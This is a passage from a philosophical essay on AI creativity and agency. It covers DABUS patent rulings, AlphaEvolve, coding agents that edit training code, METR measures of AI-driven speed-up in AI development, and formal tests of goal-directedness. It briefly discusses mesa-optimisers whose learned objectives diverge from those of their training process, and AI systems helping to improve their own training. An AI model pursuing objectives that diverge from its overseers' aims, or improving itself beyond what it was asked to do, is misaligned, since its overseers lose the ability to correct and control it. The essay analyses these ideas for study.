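Gaut, Paul and Stokes have to say that people who call evolution creative are speaking loosely. That seems a minor drawback, since people also say that nature "chooses" without meaning it literally. The product-first view has a more serious one. Currie and Turner accept that someone who thrashes about in a dark room full of paint, and happens to produce a brilliant abstract picture, has taken part in a creative process, and that in some contexts even the forces that formed a mud puddle might count as creative. The view therefore doesn't distinguish a person who can paint from a person who got lucky, and that distinction is a large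 part of what we want to know when we ask whether someone is creative.

The substitute for flair handles luck better, because selection builds on what works and a spill doesn't. But it may still count too many things as creative, such as river networks. A river network responds to slope and rock, its exact shape is hard to predict, and geologists have long asked how such shapes arise. Only the requirement to work in Boden's ways might exclude it, and someone could describe water finding its way downhill as exploration, which is one of those ways.

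Currie and Turner also mention the compromise of recognising two kinds of creativity, one with goals and understanding and one without. They slightly prefer a single concept but admit that the choice is partly a matter of taste. The compromise looks best here because it lets everyone keep their examples and makes it obvious that the word "creative" alone doesn't show whether there is an agent.

### The dispute over AI systems

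In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard argues that AI can create but can't be creative. The paper appeared in a 2025 journal volume, but she wrote it in the summer of 2023 about GPT-4 and the image generator Dall-E 2. She imagines two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book. The other starts with a vague idea and finds out what she can make as she goes. Brainard says only the second is creative, because she is motivated by curiosity and uses her agency to learn something. In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard similarly describes creativity as successful exploration, which only agents can achieve.

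She gives several reasons for denying that AI systems are creative. One is that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" for working through intermediate steps and criticising its own ideas. This was a fair point in 2023, but newer models routinely reason at length and revise their plans before they answer, so the point no longer distinguishes AI systems from artists. Another reason is that ChatGPT said it had no preferences when she asked. That is weak evidence, because developers train chatbots in how to talk about themselves.

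Her better argument is that nothing an AI system learns matters to it, and that it pursues nothing unless someone tells it to. In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) had raised the related problem that creative programs generally can't explain why they create without ultimately referring to their designers' goals. A coding agent may read log files that nobody told it to read, but on Brainard's view this wouldn't be curiosity if it did so only to finish its task.

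In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan answers the claim that creating requires agency by arguing that some outcomes are neither intended nor accidental. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, though the guitar doesn't intend it. He thinks that training similarly tunes a neural network, and that experience and genes tune a songwriter. He quotes Neil Young, who says he stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking, and starts again when an idea comes from nowhere. Langland-Hassan takes this to show that people can create without intending to.

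The example helps his argument less than it seems to. Young may not intend any particular line, but he sits down to write a song, notices when the process is going wrong, and stops. This is close to the ongoing evaluation that Gaut requires.

Helliwell accepts most of Gaut's account and argues that AI could satisfy it. Gaut denied that computers could be creative because he doubted that they could understand anything, so Helliwell suggests that skill could take the place of understanding. Gaut describes a skill as a learnable accomplishment that improves with practice and that not everyone has, and Helliwell thinks that some trained networks meet this description. As an example of evaluation, she cites generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another scores them. But the scoring happens during training, and the first network can then make images without it. A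 coding agent that runs its program, reads the error messages and rewrites the faulty part comes closer to evaluating its work in Gaut's sense.

Helliwell concludes that an AI system could have flair without being an agent, since she takes full agency to require intentions. In *Creativity, Agency, and AI* (2025), she argues that a minimal kind of agency, being directed towards an end, would satisfy the reasons philosophers have for requiring agency. The two conclusions are compatible because she uses "agency" in a demanding sense in the first and a modest sense in the second.

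In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) propose dropping the requirement that creativity involve conscious, intentional agency. They report that the philosopher Tom McClelland also considers AI creative without intentional agency. McClelland notes that defenders of AI creativity could deny that agency requires consciousness, but he thinks this leads to a "dialectical stalemate" because their opponents can just as easily insist that it does.

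Pearson and colleagues begin with how people talk. Philosophers who think creativity requires agency often rely on what sounds right, so it would be a problem for them if people are now comfortable calling AI creative. Pearson and colleagues compared how often "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appeared in Google's collection of digitised books from 1900 to 2022, and found that "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They searched for the same phrases in a large collection of online news from 2010 to 2022, and "creative AI" had become more common there too.

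They admit that these counts don't prove that people think AI is creative. A sentence containing "creative AI" may deny that it exists or just report on the debate. Even writers who use the phrase approvingly may not have thought much about it. A simpler explanation is that "creative AI" often means AI for creative work. Brainard notes that we can call a painter's brush and palette creative tools, and nobody infers that the brush is creative. Both series also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss nearly all of the period in which the public has used chatbots.

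Pearson and colleagues say that their argument doesn't depend on the counts. They propose that creativity is an ability: a creative system is organised so that it could produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. This explains why the person who knocked over the paints wasn't creative, since they couldn't do it again. It also explains why intentions seem so important. If someone says what they mean to make and then makes it, we have good evidence of an ability. But we can get such evidence in other ways, such as by watching a system succeed many times or adapt when it meets an obstacle.

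This account is attractive, but it still implies that anything creative is an agent in a modest sense. Pearson and colleagues use "agent" for any goal-directed system, and they require a creative system to produce things in a goal-directed way. However, they explain "goal-directed" as "non-random", which is far too weak, since a river doesn't cut its channels at random and yet has no goal. They also want to allow that evolution is creative, even though they describe it as blind.

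Whether current systems are creative therefore depends heavily on which kind of creativity someone has in mind. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) find that agents built on language models are creative if judged by their outputs, though not at the highest level, but lack important aspects of creativity if judged by the process behind those outputs.

### From the product to the agent

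Suppose that creating something requires agency, and that a coding agent writes a new training method that works better than the old one. The method's novelty and value don't show that the coding agent created it, because an oyster's pearl can be new and valuable too. We would also need to know that the coding agent is an agent in the philosophical sense, so citing its creativity as proof of its agency would be circular.

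If creating something doesn't require agency, we can say that an AI system created a method without first deciding whether the system is an agent. But natural selection may then have created the eye, so creating something is not evidence of agency.

New and valuable products come from both agents and non-agents, so we cannot use them to recognise creating and then infer that there is an agent. Someone might object that we often recognise a thing without first checking everything it requires. For example, we call something water without testing it for hydrogen, and can still infer that it contains hydrogen. But that inference works because hardly anything else looks, tastes and boils as water does.

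Evidence about the process is more useful than the product alone. Suppose the coding agent tries a change to the training code, sees that it makes the other model worse, and finds a different route to the same improvement. On Pearson and colleagues' account, that is some evidence of creative ability. It is also evidence that the system pursues a goal, and it is just as strong if we never ask whether the system is creative. Both conclusions require evidence beyond the product, and once we have it, calling the system creative adds nothing to the case for its agency.

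### Inventors in patent law

Patent offices have faced a practical version of the question. Starting in 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied in several countries for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and a lamp that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. He named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. He said no human had devised either invention, and claimed the patents for himself as the machine's owner.

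In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" who invented or discovered something, and the court held that "individual" means a human being. It relied on the word's ordinary meaning, a Supreme Court decision about the same word in another law, and the Act's use of "himself or herself" for inventors. The judges said they did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", meaning the nature of invention and the rights of AI systems.

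The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. It held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to patents on what it produced. But it added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office revised its guidance on AI-assisted inventions to treat AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. An inventor has to be a person who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Under the 2024 guidance, a person using AI had to have made a significant contribution, a test that comes from cases about joint inventors. The Office dropped that test for a person working alone with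 AI, because an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor.

Conceiving an invention is much like designing in the strong sense, since both involve having the thing in mind. But the Office looks for conception only in human beings, so it would class a coding agent as an instrument regardless of how it worked. The courts decided whom an applicant may name as an inventor, but did not decide whether DABUS or any other machine has agency.

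## Choosing which system to judge

Stephen Thaler could write "DABUS" on a patent form as if it named one thing, but with most AI systems it is hard to say what such a name would refer to. For example, an evolutionary program search called AlphaEvolve found code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, and Google was using it by May 2025. Because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe this in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as Gemini optimising its own training process.

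"The AI that designed the code" could mean at least six things here:

- the trained model, a large file of numbers (its weights) that stays the same while people use it
- one running copy of the model, working on one piece of text
- the model together with its tools and memory
- the whole design loop, which produces variants, scores them and builds on the better ones
- the training process that made the model
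- the people and machines together, which is what someone means by saying that Google did it

Some of these can plan and others can't, and some contain the goal of faster training while others don't.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A person begins by writing the evaluator, usually a function in the programming language Python that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Suppose the problem is to find the largest possible graph with a certain property. The evaluator runs the candidate to get a graph, checks that it has the property, and returns its size. The person also supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Then a loop begins:

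1. A database of earlier programs and their scores supplies one program to improve and a few others as inspiration.
2. A component called the prompt sampler combines these with instructions and any background material the person has provided.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
4. Ordinary software makes the change, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
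5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

In the basic version, the language model is used only in step 3. Novikov and colleagues used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. A model can also help write the prompts, or grade qualities such as simplicity that are hard to put into a formula. But people wrote the algorithm that picks programs from the database. It draws on two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each kind and one that divides the programs into separate populations, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

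AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and, like Strassen's, can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In Google's data centres, a scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The 1% saving in Gemini's training came from making one component 23% faster.

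Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, then applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but it sometimes struggled when scores didn't rise smoothly as solutions got better. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further results, including quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. All Google Cloud customers have been able to buy access since July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

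Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed. On the matrix problem, the results got worse when the model always started from the same initial program, when the prompts had no background material, and when they used only a small model. Georgiev and colleagues found that the model's contribution varies with the problem. On an easy one, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a weak model many times, for a total of a few dollars. On a harder one, the weak model never found the most elaborate constructions. So we can't credit the language model with a fixed share of the design work, and on easy problems much of the credit belongs to the repeated scoring and selection.

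### Where the goal comes from

A diagram by Novikov and colleagues divides the work between a human who defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve, which figures out "How?". In the matrix case, the "what" was fewer multiplications, and the evaluator rewarded that. The model got some information about this aim from the prompt, but if someone had secretly changed the evaluator to reward more multiplications, the database would have started to fill with wasteful programs, even though the model and its instructions were the same. So if anything in AlphaEvolve has a goal, it is probably the loop rather than the model alone.

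Deciding what to ask for can be a large part of the work. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the subject experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A description of the search alone omits those months of design work.

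Several newer systems divide the work differently. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that every such system makes decisions about governing the search, proposing candidates and judging them. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed algorithm governs the search, a language model proposes candidates, and the user's evaluator judges them. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent both governs the search and proposes candidates. It looks up past attempts, runs its own experiments, drops unpromising directions and decides what to try next, while the evaluator stays out of its reach. The paper reports better scores at lower cost than earlier systems.

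Ai and colleagues, however, gave the job of governing to separate software, because in their tests a coding agent that both proposed and governed got lower scores at higher cost. Some systems mix designs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps the evolutionary search but uses a long-running agent to develop each candidate, and *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) adds a supervisor agent that redesigns the team of agents between rounds.

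Google DeepMind has also moved towards teams of agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes a quantum computing project; Shirobokov had helped develop AlphaEvolve. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), several teams of Gemini 4 agents worked on each problem. An idea had to pass Lean, a program that checks proofs, before it could enter a shared notebook, and agents from each team met every four hours to compare proposals. They reduced the resources needed for one circuit for studying nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8. The researchers say their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and their design of the teams led to the results, so their claim is about people and machines together.

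All of these could be called evolutionary program search, or something close to it. But a fixed procedure that calls a model and a coding agent that directs its own search could score very differently on planning, even if they found the same program.

### A coding agent that edits training code

A coding agent is a simpler loop. The language model reads the task and writes a command, such as one to open a file. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. The growing text is the agent's working memory, and the agent may also keep notes in files. The model's weights don't change while the agent works.

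The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of such agents by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and METR's test, 82 improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models the code from the 78th record and a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR checked and found that the gains were only random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that a person needs about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. Newer models may well do better.

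Here the goal came from the people who set up the contest, and METR passed it on to the agents. Volunteers had already made nearly all the design decisions in the code. The language model decided what to change and which experiments to run, its tools ran the experiments, and METR's checks distinguished real improvements from lucky results. The model that the code trains was only the product. The table shows how much the answer depends on which of these we call "the AI".

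| What "the AI" refers to | Where the aim of faster training is | What a failed attempt changes |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Nowhere in particular, since the same weights serve many tasks | Nothing |
| One running copy | In the instructions it has read | The text it reads next |
| The model with tools and memory | In its instructions and notes | Its text, notes and files |
| The whole design loop | In the instructions and the scoring | Also which version of the code survives |
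| The process that trained the coding model | Nowhere, since it ended before the task began | Nothing |
| People and machines together | In the people who set the task | Any of these, and perhaps the aim itself |

One copy of a model may be editing training code to make training faster while another copy helps someone write a wedding speech. It would be odd to say that the weights are trying to do both. If anything is trying to speed up training, it is the particular copy editing the code, together with its instructions and any tools it uses.

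### How much AI development agents do

AI companies now use coding agents for this kind of work every day, although people still direct much of it. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but stressed that this number is also very uncertain.

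Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure partly because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. In informal polls, some employees put their personal speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence about the company as a whole. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous work was not yet the main source of progress. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

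Google DeepMind was more cautious about itself in October 2026, reporting no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

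The company-wide figures measure people and machines together. If AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic would be slower without it. But it would also be much slower without compilers, and nobody thinks this makes a compiler an agent. OpenAI's figures for unaided work are more relevant, because an agent that finishes a four-hour task alone has probably run into unexpected problems and worked around them, which is the sort of behaviour used to test for goals. However, a completion rate doesn't show how the agent completed the tasks.

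### Whether automating AI development takes one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI development could be automated without a single agent that rewrites its own code to become more capable, which is what people who worry about AI improving itself often picture. Separate AI services could each do a narrower task, such as choosing an architecture, preparing data, training or testing, and pass on the results. Better services would then help to make better services, much as programmers use compilers to write new compilers, but no single system would have to pursue improvement as a goal. Drexler did not say that self-improving agents were impossible, only that people wouldn't need them to get the benefits of automated AI development.

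AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini is a good example of what he meant. The search found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, Google put it into production, and training Gemini became cheaper. Gemini models both proposed the change and were trained with it, but neither the model that proposed it nor the evaluator that timed it needed to represent a plan to improve Gemini.

The main reply is that economic pressure favours agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued this in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, against earlier proposals to build AI as a mere tool. A system that waits for a person to approve every step is slow, so competitors who let theirs act alone will tend to get ahead. Branwen also thought agents would be better at intellectual work, because they could choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

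The results of Farahbakhsh and colleagues support Branwen on this point, since their coding agent did better when it ran the search. The results of Ai and colleagues are more favourable to Drexler, because splitting up the work made it cheaper and better, though they still use a full coding agent to propose candidates. Developers currently seem to be moving towards agents, in the engineer's sense, that work within limited roles, and Drexler's account allows for this.

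Neither side argues about whether such systems meet a philosopher's criteria for agency. But Drexler's services show that a collection of systems could redesign AI even if none of them had that goal, and that one system could have a narrow goal that the collection doesn't share.

### Whether agency depends on the choice

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the difficulty is a general one. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency into four conditions, and argue that checking each one requires a choice:

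- where to draw the boundary
- which variables to use in working out whether the system is the source of its own actions
- what makes a goal meaningful
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

The four choices together are called a reference frame. The third choice is necessary because almost anything can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill.

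AlphaEvolve shows what difference the boundary makes. Let M be the language model, h the evaluator, S the algorithm that builds a prompt, and D the contents of the database after a certain number of steps. Treating the model's reply as a complete program for simplicity, each step is:

- new program: x = M(S(D))
- new database: D together with the pair (x, h(x))

Suppose we count something as adapting only if the results of its earlier outputs leave a lasting change inside it. Whether we find adaptation then depends on where we draw the system's boundary, even though the computer does the same thing either way. M alone does not adapt, because its weights are the same after 10,000 steps and it would answer the first prompt in the same range of ways as it did at the start. The larger system of M, S, h and D does adapt, because D has changed and new proposals build on what scored well.

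The answer also depends on what counts as adapting. If any change in output caused by a change in input counts, then M adapts every time it receives a new prompt, wherever we draw the boundary.

Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which goes further than their examples justify. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second helps to work out when she will arrive. Similarly, some frames are better than others for a particular question about an AI system, and once we have fixed the frame, the answer isn't up to us. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a criterion.

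### An optimising process and what it produces

The training process is easy to confuse with the model because it shaped everything the model does. Evan Hubinger and colleagues separated the two in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in a direction that reduces its errors. This is an optimising process because it searches for weights that score well. The network it produces may simply turn inputs into outputs without searching, or it may search through options and rate them against an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser, and the process that produced it the base optimiser.

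A system that designs another can have different objectives from the system it produces. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but the people it produced often want other things and use contraception. A product can also serve an objective without optimising anything, as hearts and windscreen wipers do.

AlphaEvolve has a mode in which one search produces other searches, and we can read the code of both. Georgiev and colleagues explain that in this mode the programs in the database are methods for finding a mathematical object, rather than descriptions of it. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, in which it may try millions of possibilities, and it is scored on the best object it finds. Programs that make big improvements to a poor starting point tend to do well early on, and programs that make fine adjustments do well later. Because the outer loop compares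 programs while each program compares mathematical objects, a description of how one searches would be wrong about the other.

Agency in a product doesn't show that its producer has agency. Natural selection produced people, who are agents, but there is little reason to call natural selection an agent. Likewise, if gradient descent produces a coding model that pursues goals, it doesn't follow that gradient descent pursues any. Agency in a producer doesn't show that its product has agency either. People make pocket calculators, which aren't agents, and a coding agent that pursues a goal could write training code for a model that only sorts photographs.

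### Drawing the boundary

A workable rule is to start from the behaviour in question, find the smallest set of parts that chooses and carries out each next step, and apply every criterion of agency to that same set. The set excludes anything that only supplies power, materials or history.

For AlphaEvolve, the set contains the database, the prompt sampler, the language model and the evaluator. The evaluator is included because its scores help determine which programs the search builds on. For the coding agent, the set contains one running copy of the model, with its tools and notes, for the length of the task. The training code it works on and the speed test it uses are outside the set. If the agent rewrites itself, there is also the question of whether it is still the same system afterwards. For natural selection, the set is a population in its surroundings, and for a river network, it is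 the water and the ground it cuts. For the self-compiling compiler, the set is just the running program, and the source code it translates is its input.

People are part of the system being judged if they choose its steps. If an engineer reads each result and picks the next experiment, the smallest system that chooses the steps includes her, and any goal we find may be hers alone. If she only sets the task and comes back the next morning, she is outside the system, although the goal still came from her.

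The boundary is too narrow if we repeatedly need something outside it to explain what the system does next. For example, nobody could explain why AlphaEvolve's later proposals are better than its early ones by looking only at the model's weights. The boundary is too wide if we could remove a part without affecting the behaviour, or if one part would meet all the criteria on its own. A company with a thousand engineers and one spell-checker contains plenty of agency, but this is not evidence that the spell-checker has any.

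The hardest mistake to notice is changing the boundary of the system being judged from one criterion to the next. Someone might credit an AI system with a goal because its engineers have one, with learning because training changed its weights, and with persistence because the design loop ran all night. Each of these could be true of something, yet there might be no single system that meets all three criteria. Anyone who changes the boundary has to apply every criterion again.

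## Testing for the pursuit of a goal

Once we know which system to judge, it makes sense to look for a goal first, because on Dung's account the other dimensions of agency presuppose one. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so most tests start from behaviour. Many of them build on Dennett's account of the physical, design and intentional stances.

### When it pays to assume a goal

We can predict a chess computer's next move from three stances. The physical stance requires tracing the currents through its circuits, and the design stance requires reading its program. The intentional stance requires only assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then looking for the best move. Someone who has never seen the program can predict in this way that the computer will take an undefended queen. But assuming that it wants to win doesn't help us predict what it will do if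 it overheats.

As Dennett stressed, we can take the intentional stance towards anything. In *True Believers* (1981), he joked that a lectern might be a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but we already knew it would stay where it was. The stance is useful only when it lets us predict things that we couldn't predict otherwise, or could predict only with far more work.

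Dennett also held that anything we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. His critics reply that two systems could behave identically while only one of them had a mind, for example if the other looked up every response in an enormous table. We can use the stance as a test without settling that dispute, by treating its success as evidence that a system pursues a goal and leaving open whether the system also has desires in the ordinary sense.

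### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links what it observes to what it does. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. If we start with even odds, Bayes's rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

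Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals we are considering, and D is its probability averaged over all the rules. In the most general version, simpler goals and rules get more weight. A falling stone then counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, and Newton's laws do. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is more like an agent, because the rule it follows is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is borderline, since "it wants the room at 20°" and "it turns the heating on below 20°" are about equally simple.

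Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. Those odds rose to nearly 100,000 to one when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because no simple rule would have produced such a long route to a place that was hard to reach. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one, and it looked like a device until the calculation allowed for agents that change goals.

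A small example makes the method's main weakness easy to see. Suppose a program has to choose among four designs for a sorting routine. It does this five times, with new designs each time, and always picks the fastest. We compare an agent that wants speed and picks the fastest design with probability 0.9 to a device that picks at random:

- probability of the five choices if it is the agent: 0.9^5 = 0.59
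- probability if it is the random device: 0.25^5 = 0.001

Starting from even odds, the probability that the program is an agent is 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.001), or 99.8%.

That is weaker evidence than it seems, because random picking was never a plausible alternative. Suppose the fastest design was also the shortest every time. A device that picks the shortest design with probability 0.9 would be exactly as likely as the agent to make those five choices, so the odds between the two stay even. Watching a thousand more choices of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

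### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that comes in degrees. It is the amount by which we predict a system's choices better if we assume that it is pursuing a certain goal than if we guess at random. They first construct a family of imaginary agents that all pursue the goal, from very competent ones to hopeless ones, and that are otherwise as random as possible. Then they find the member of the family that best predicts the real system. For each choice among n options, the measure is:

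goal-directedness = average of ln(probability the best model gave to the actual choice) − ln(1/n)

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model does the same, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. In the sorting example, a program that picks the fastest of four designs 90% of the time scores about 0.95 per choice, out of a possible 1.39.

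A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score, since that is just as unlikely to happen by accident. A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. Easy goals also produce low scores. MacDermott and colleagues found that enlarging the target area in a simulated grid lowered the score of a system that moved there perfectly, because more ways of moving would have reached it by luck. For the same reason, a program that finds the only working design out of thousands gives better evidence of a goal than a program that finds one of many working designs.

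The score depends heavily on which goal we test for. Anything that behaves predictably enough gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. If we overlook the goal a system has, its score will be misleadingly low. The score also covers only the situations in which we observed the system. In the sorting example, the device that picks the shortest design gets the same 0.95 as the agent.

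### Changing what actions lead to

To distinguish the agent from that device, we have to change which designs are fast. Suppose we move the speed test to another computer, on which short routines are slow, and let the program see the new timings. If it again picks the fastest design five times running, the probability under the agent hypothesis is still 0.59. The other device would have had to make an error every time and happen to pick the fastest of the three remaining designs, which has a probability of 0.1/3 for each choice. The odds in favour of the agent are now about 14 million to one. After a single choice, they would have been 27 to one.

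*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for acting on what it observes, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that maximises profit, by contrast, would change its price if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

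"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse on ice. The cheese is in the square to the mouse's right 90% of the time and otherwise in the square to its left. The mouse goes the way it aims 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese and has had enough tries to learn about the ice will then start aiming left. A mouse that only has a habit of stepping right will keep aiming right and get the cheese only 30% of the time.

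The method can also distinguish goals a system pursues for their own sake from those it pursues as a means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only because where the mouse ends up affects whether it gets the cheese. If we broke that connection, the mouse would have no reason to adapt.

A test for the pursuit of a goal has to change what the system's rule leads to, not just the system's inputs. A one-line program that picks whichever design has the highest score will pick different designs on a new computer, but it still follows the same rule. To test the rule, we could redefine the score as the time taken, so that a high number now means a slow design, and make this information available to the program. An agent that wanted fast software would switch to the lowest score, while the one-line program would keep picking the highest and so choose the slowest design.

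Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold and make the room colder. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple artefacts often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is fixed after training.

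A language model's weights are normally fixed after training too, but a coding agent built on it can still pass the test. A running copy can change its approach when it discovers, for instance, that a tool now does the opposite of what it used to do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" in AI systems on the same causal idea, and the definition does not include consciousness.

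Awkwardly, natural selection seems to pass this test if we treat a population's mix of traits as its policy. In the early nineteenth century, nearly all the peppered moths around Manchester were pale, which hid them from birds on pale tree bark. Soot then blackened the trees, so dark wings became the better camouflage. By the end of the century nearly all the moths there were dark, and after clean-air laws the pale ones came back. The population's mix of colours changed because the effect of wing colour had changed.

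One response is to accept that natural selection is an agent, but Okasha's reasons for not treating it as one still apply. Another is to deny that it really passes the test. To prove that their method correctly identifies agents, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent always does what is best for its goal. But selection among the side-blotched lizards cycles, and there is no goal it could be serving.

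The best response is that the test detects sensitivity to consequences, which is only part of pursuing a goal. Kenton and colleagues start from the idea that an agent acts because it expects a certain outcome, but they allow the mouse to learn about the ice from repeated trials. A population of moths also responds through repeated trials, as birds eat the badly coloured ones, without anything in the population needing to expect an outcome. So a system that passes may still lack a goal, and we also need to know whether it keeps returning to some state. Failing the test doesn't rule out a narrow goal either. The thermostat can't cope with a rewired heater, but it brings the room back to 20° after someone opens a window.

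### How hard language models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something different, namely how far a model uses the abilities it has on the task it has been given. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model's task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random choices would give an average of 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it fully used its abilities. If it actually averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

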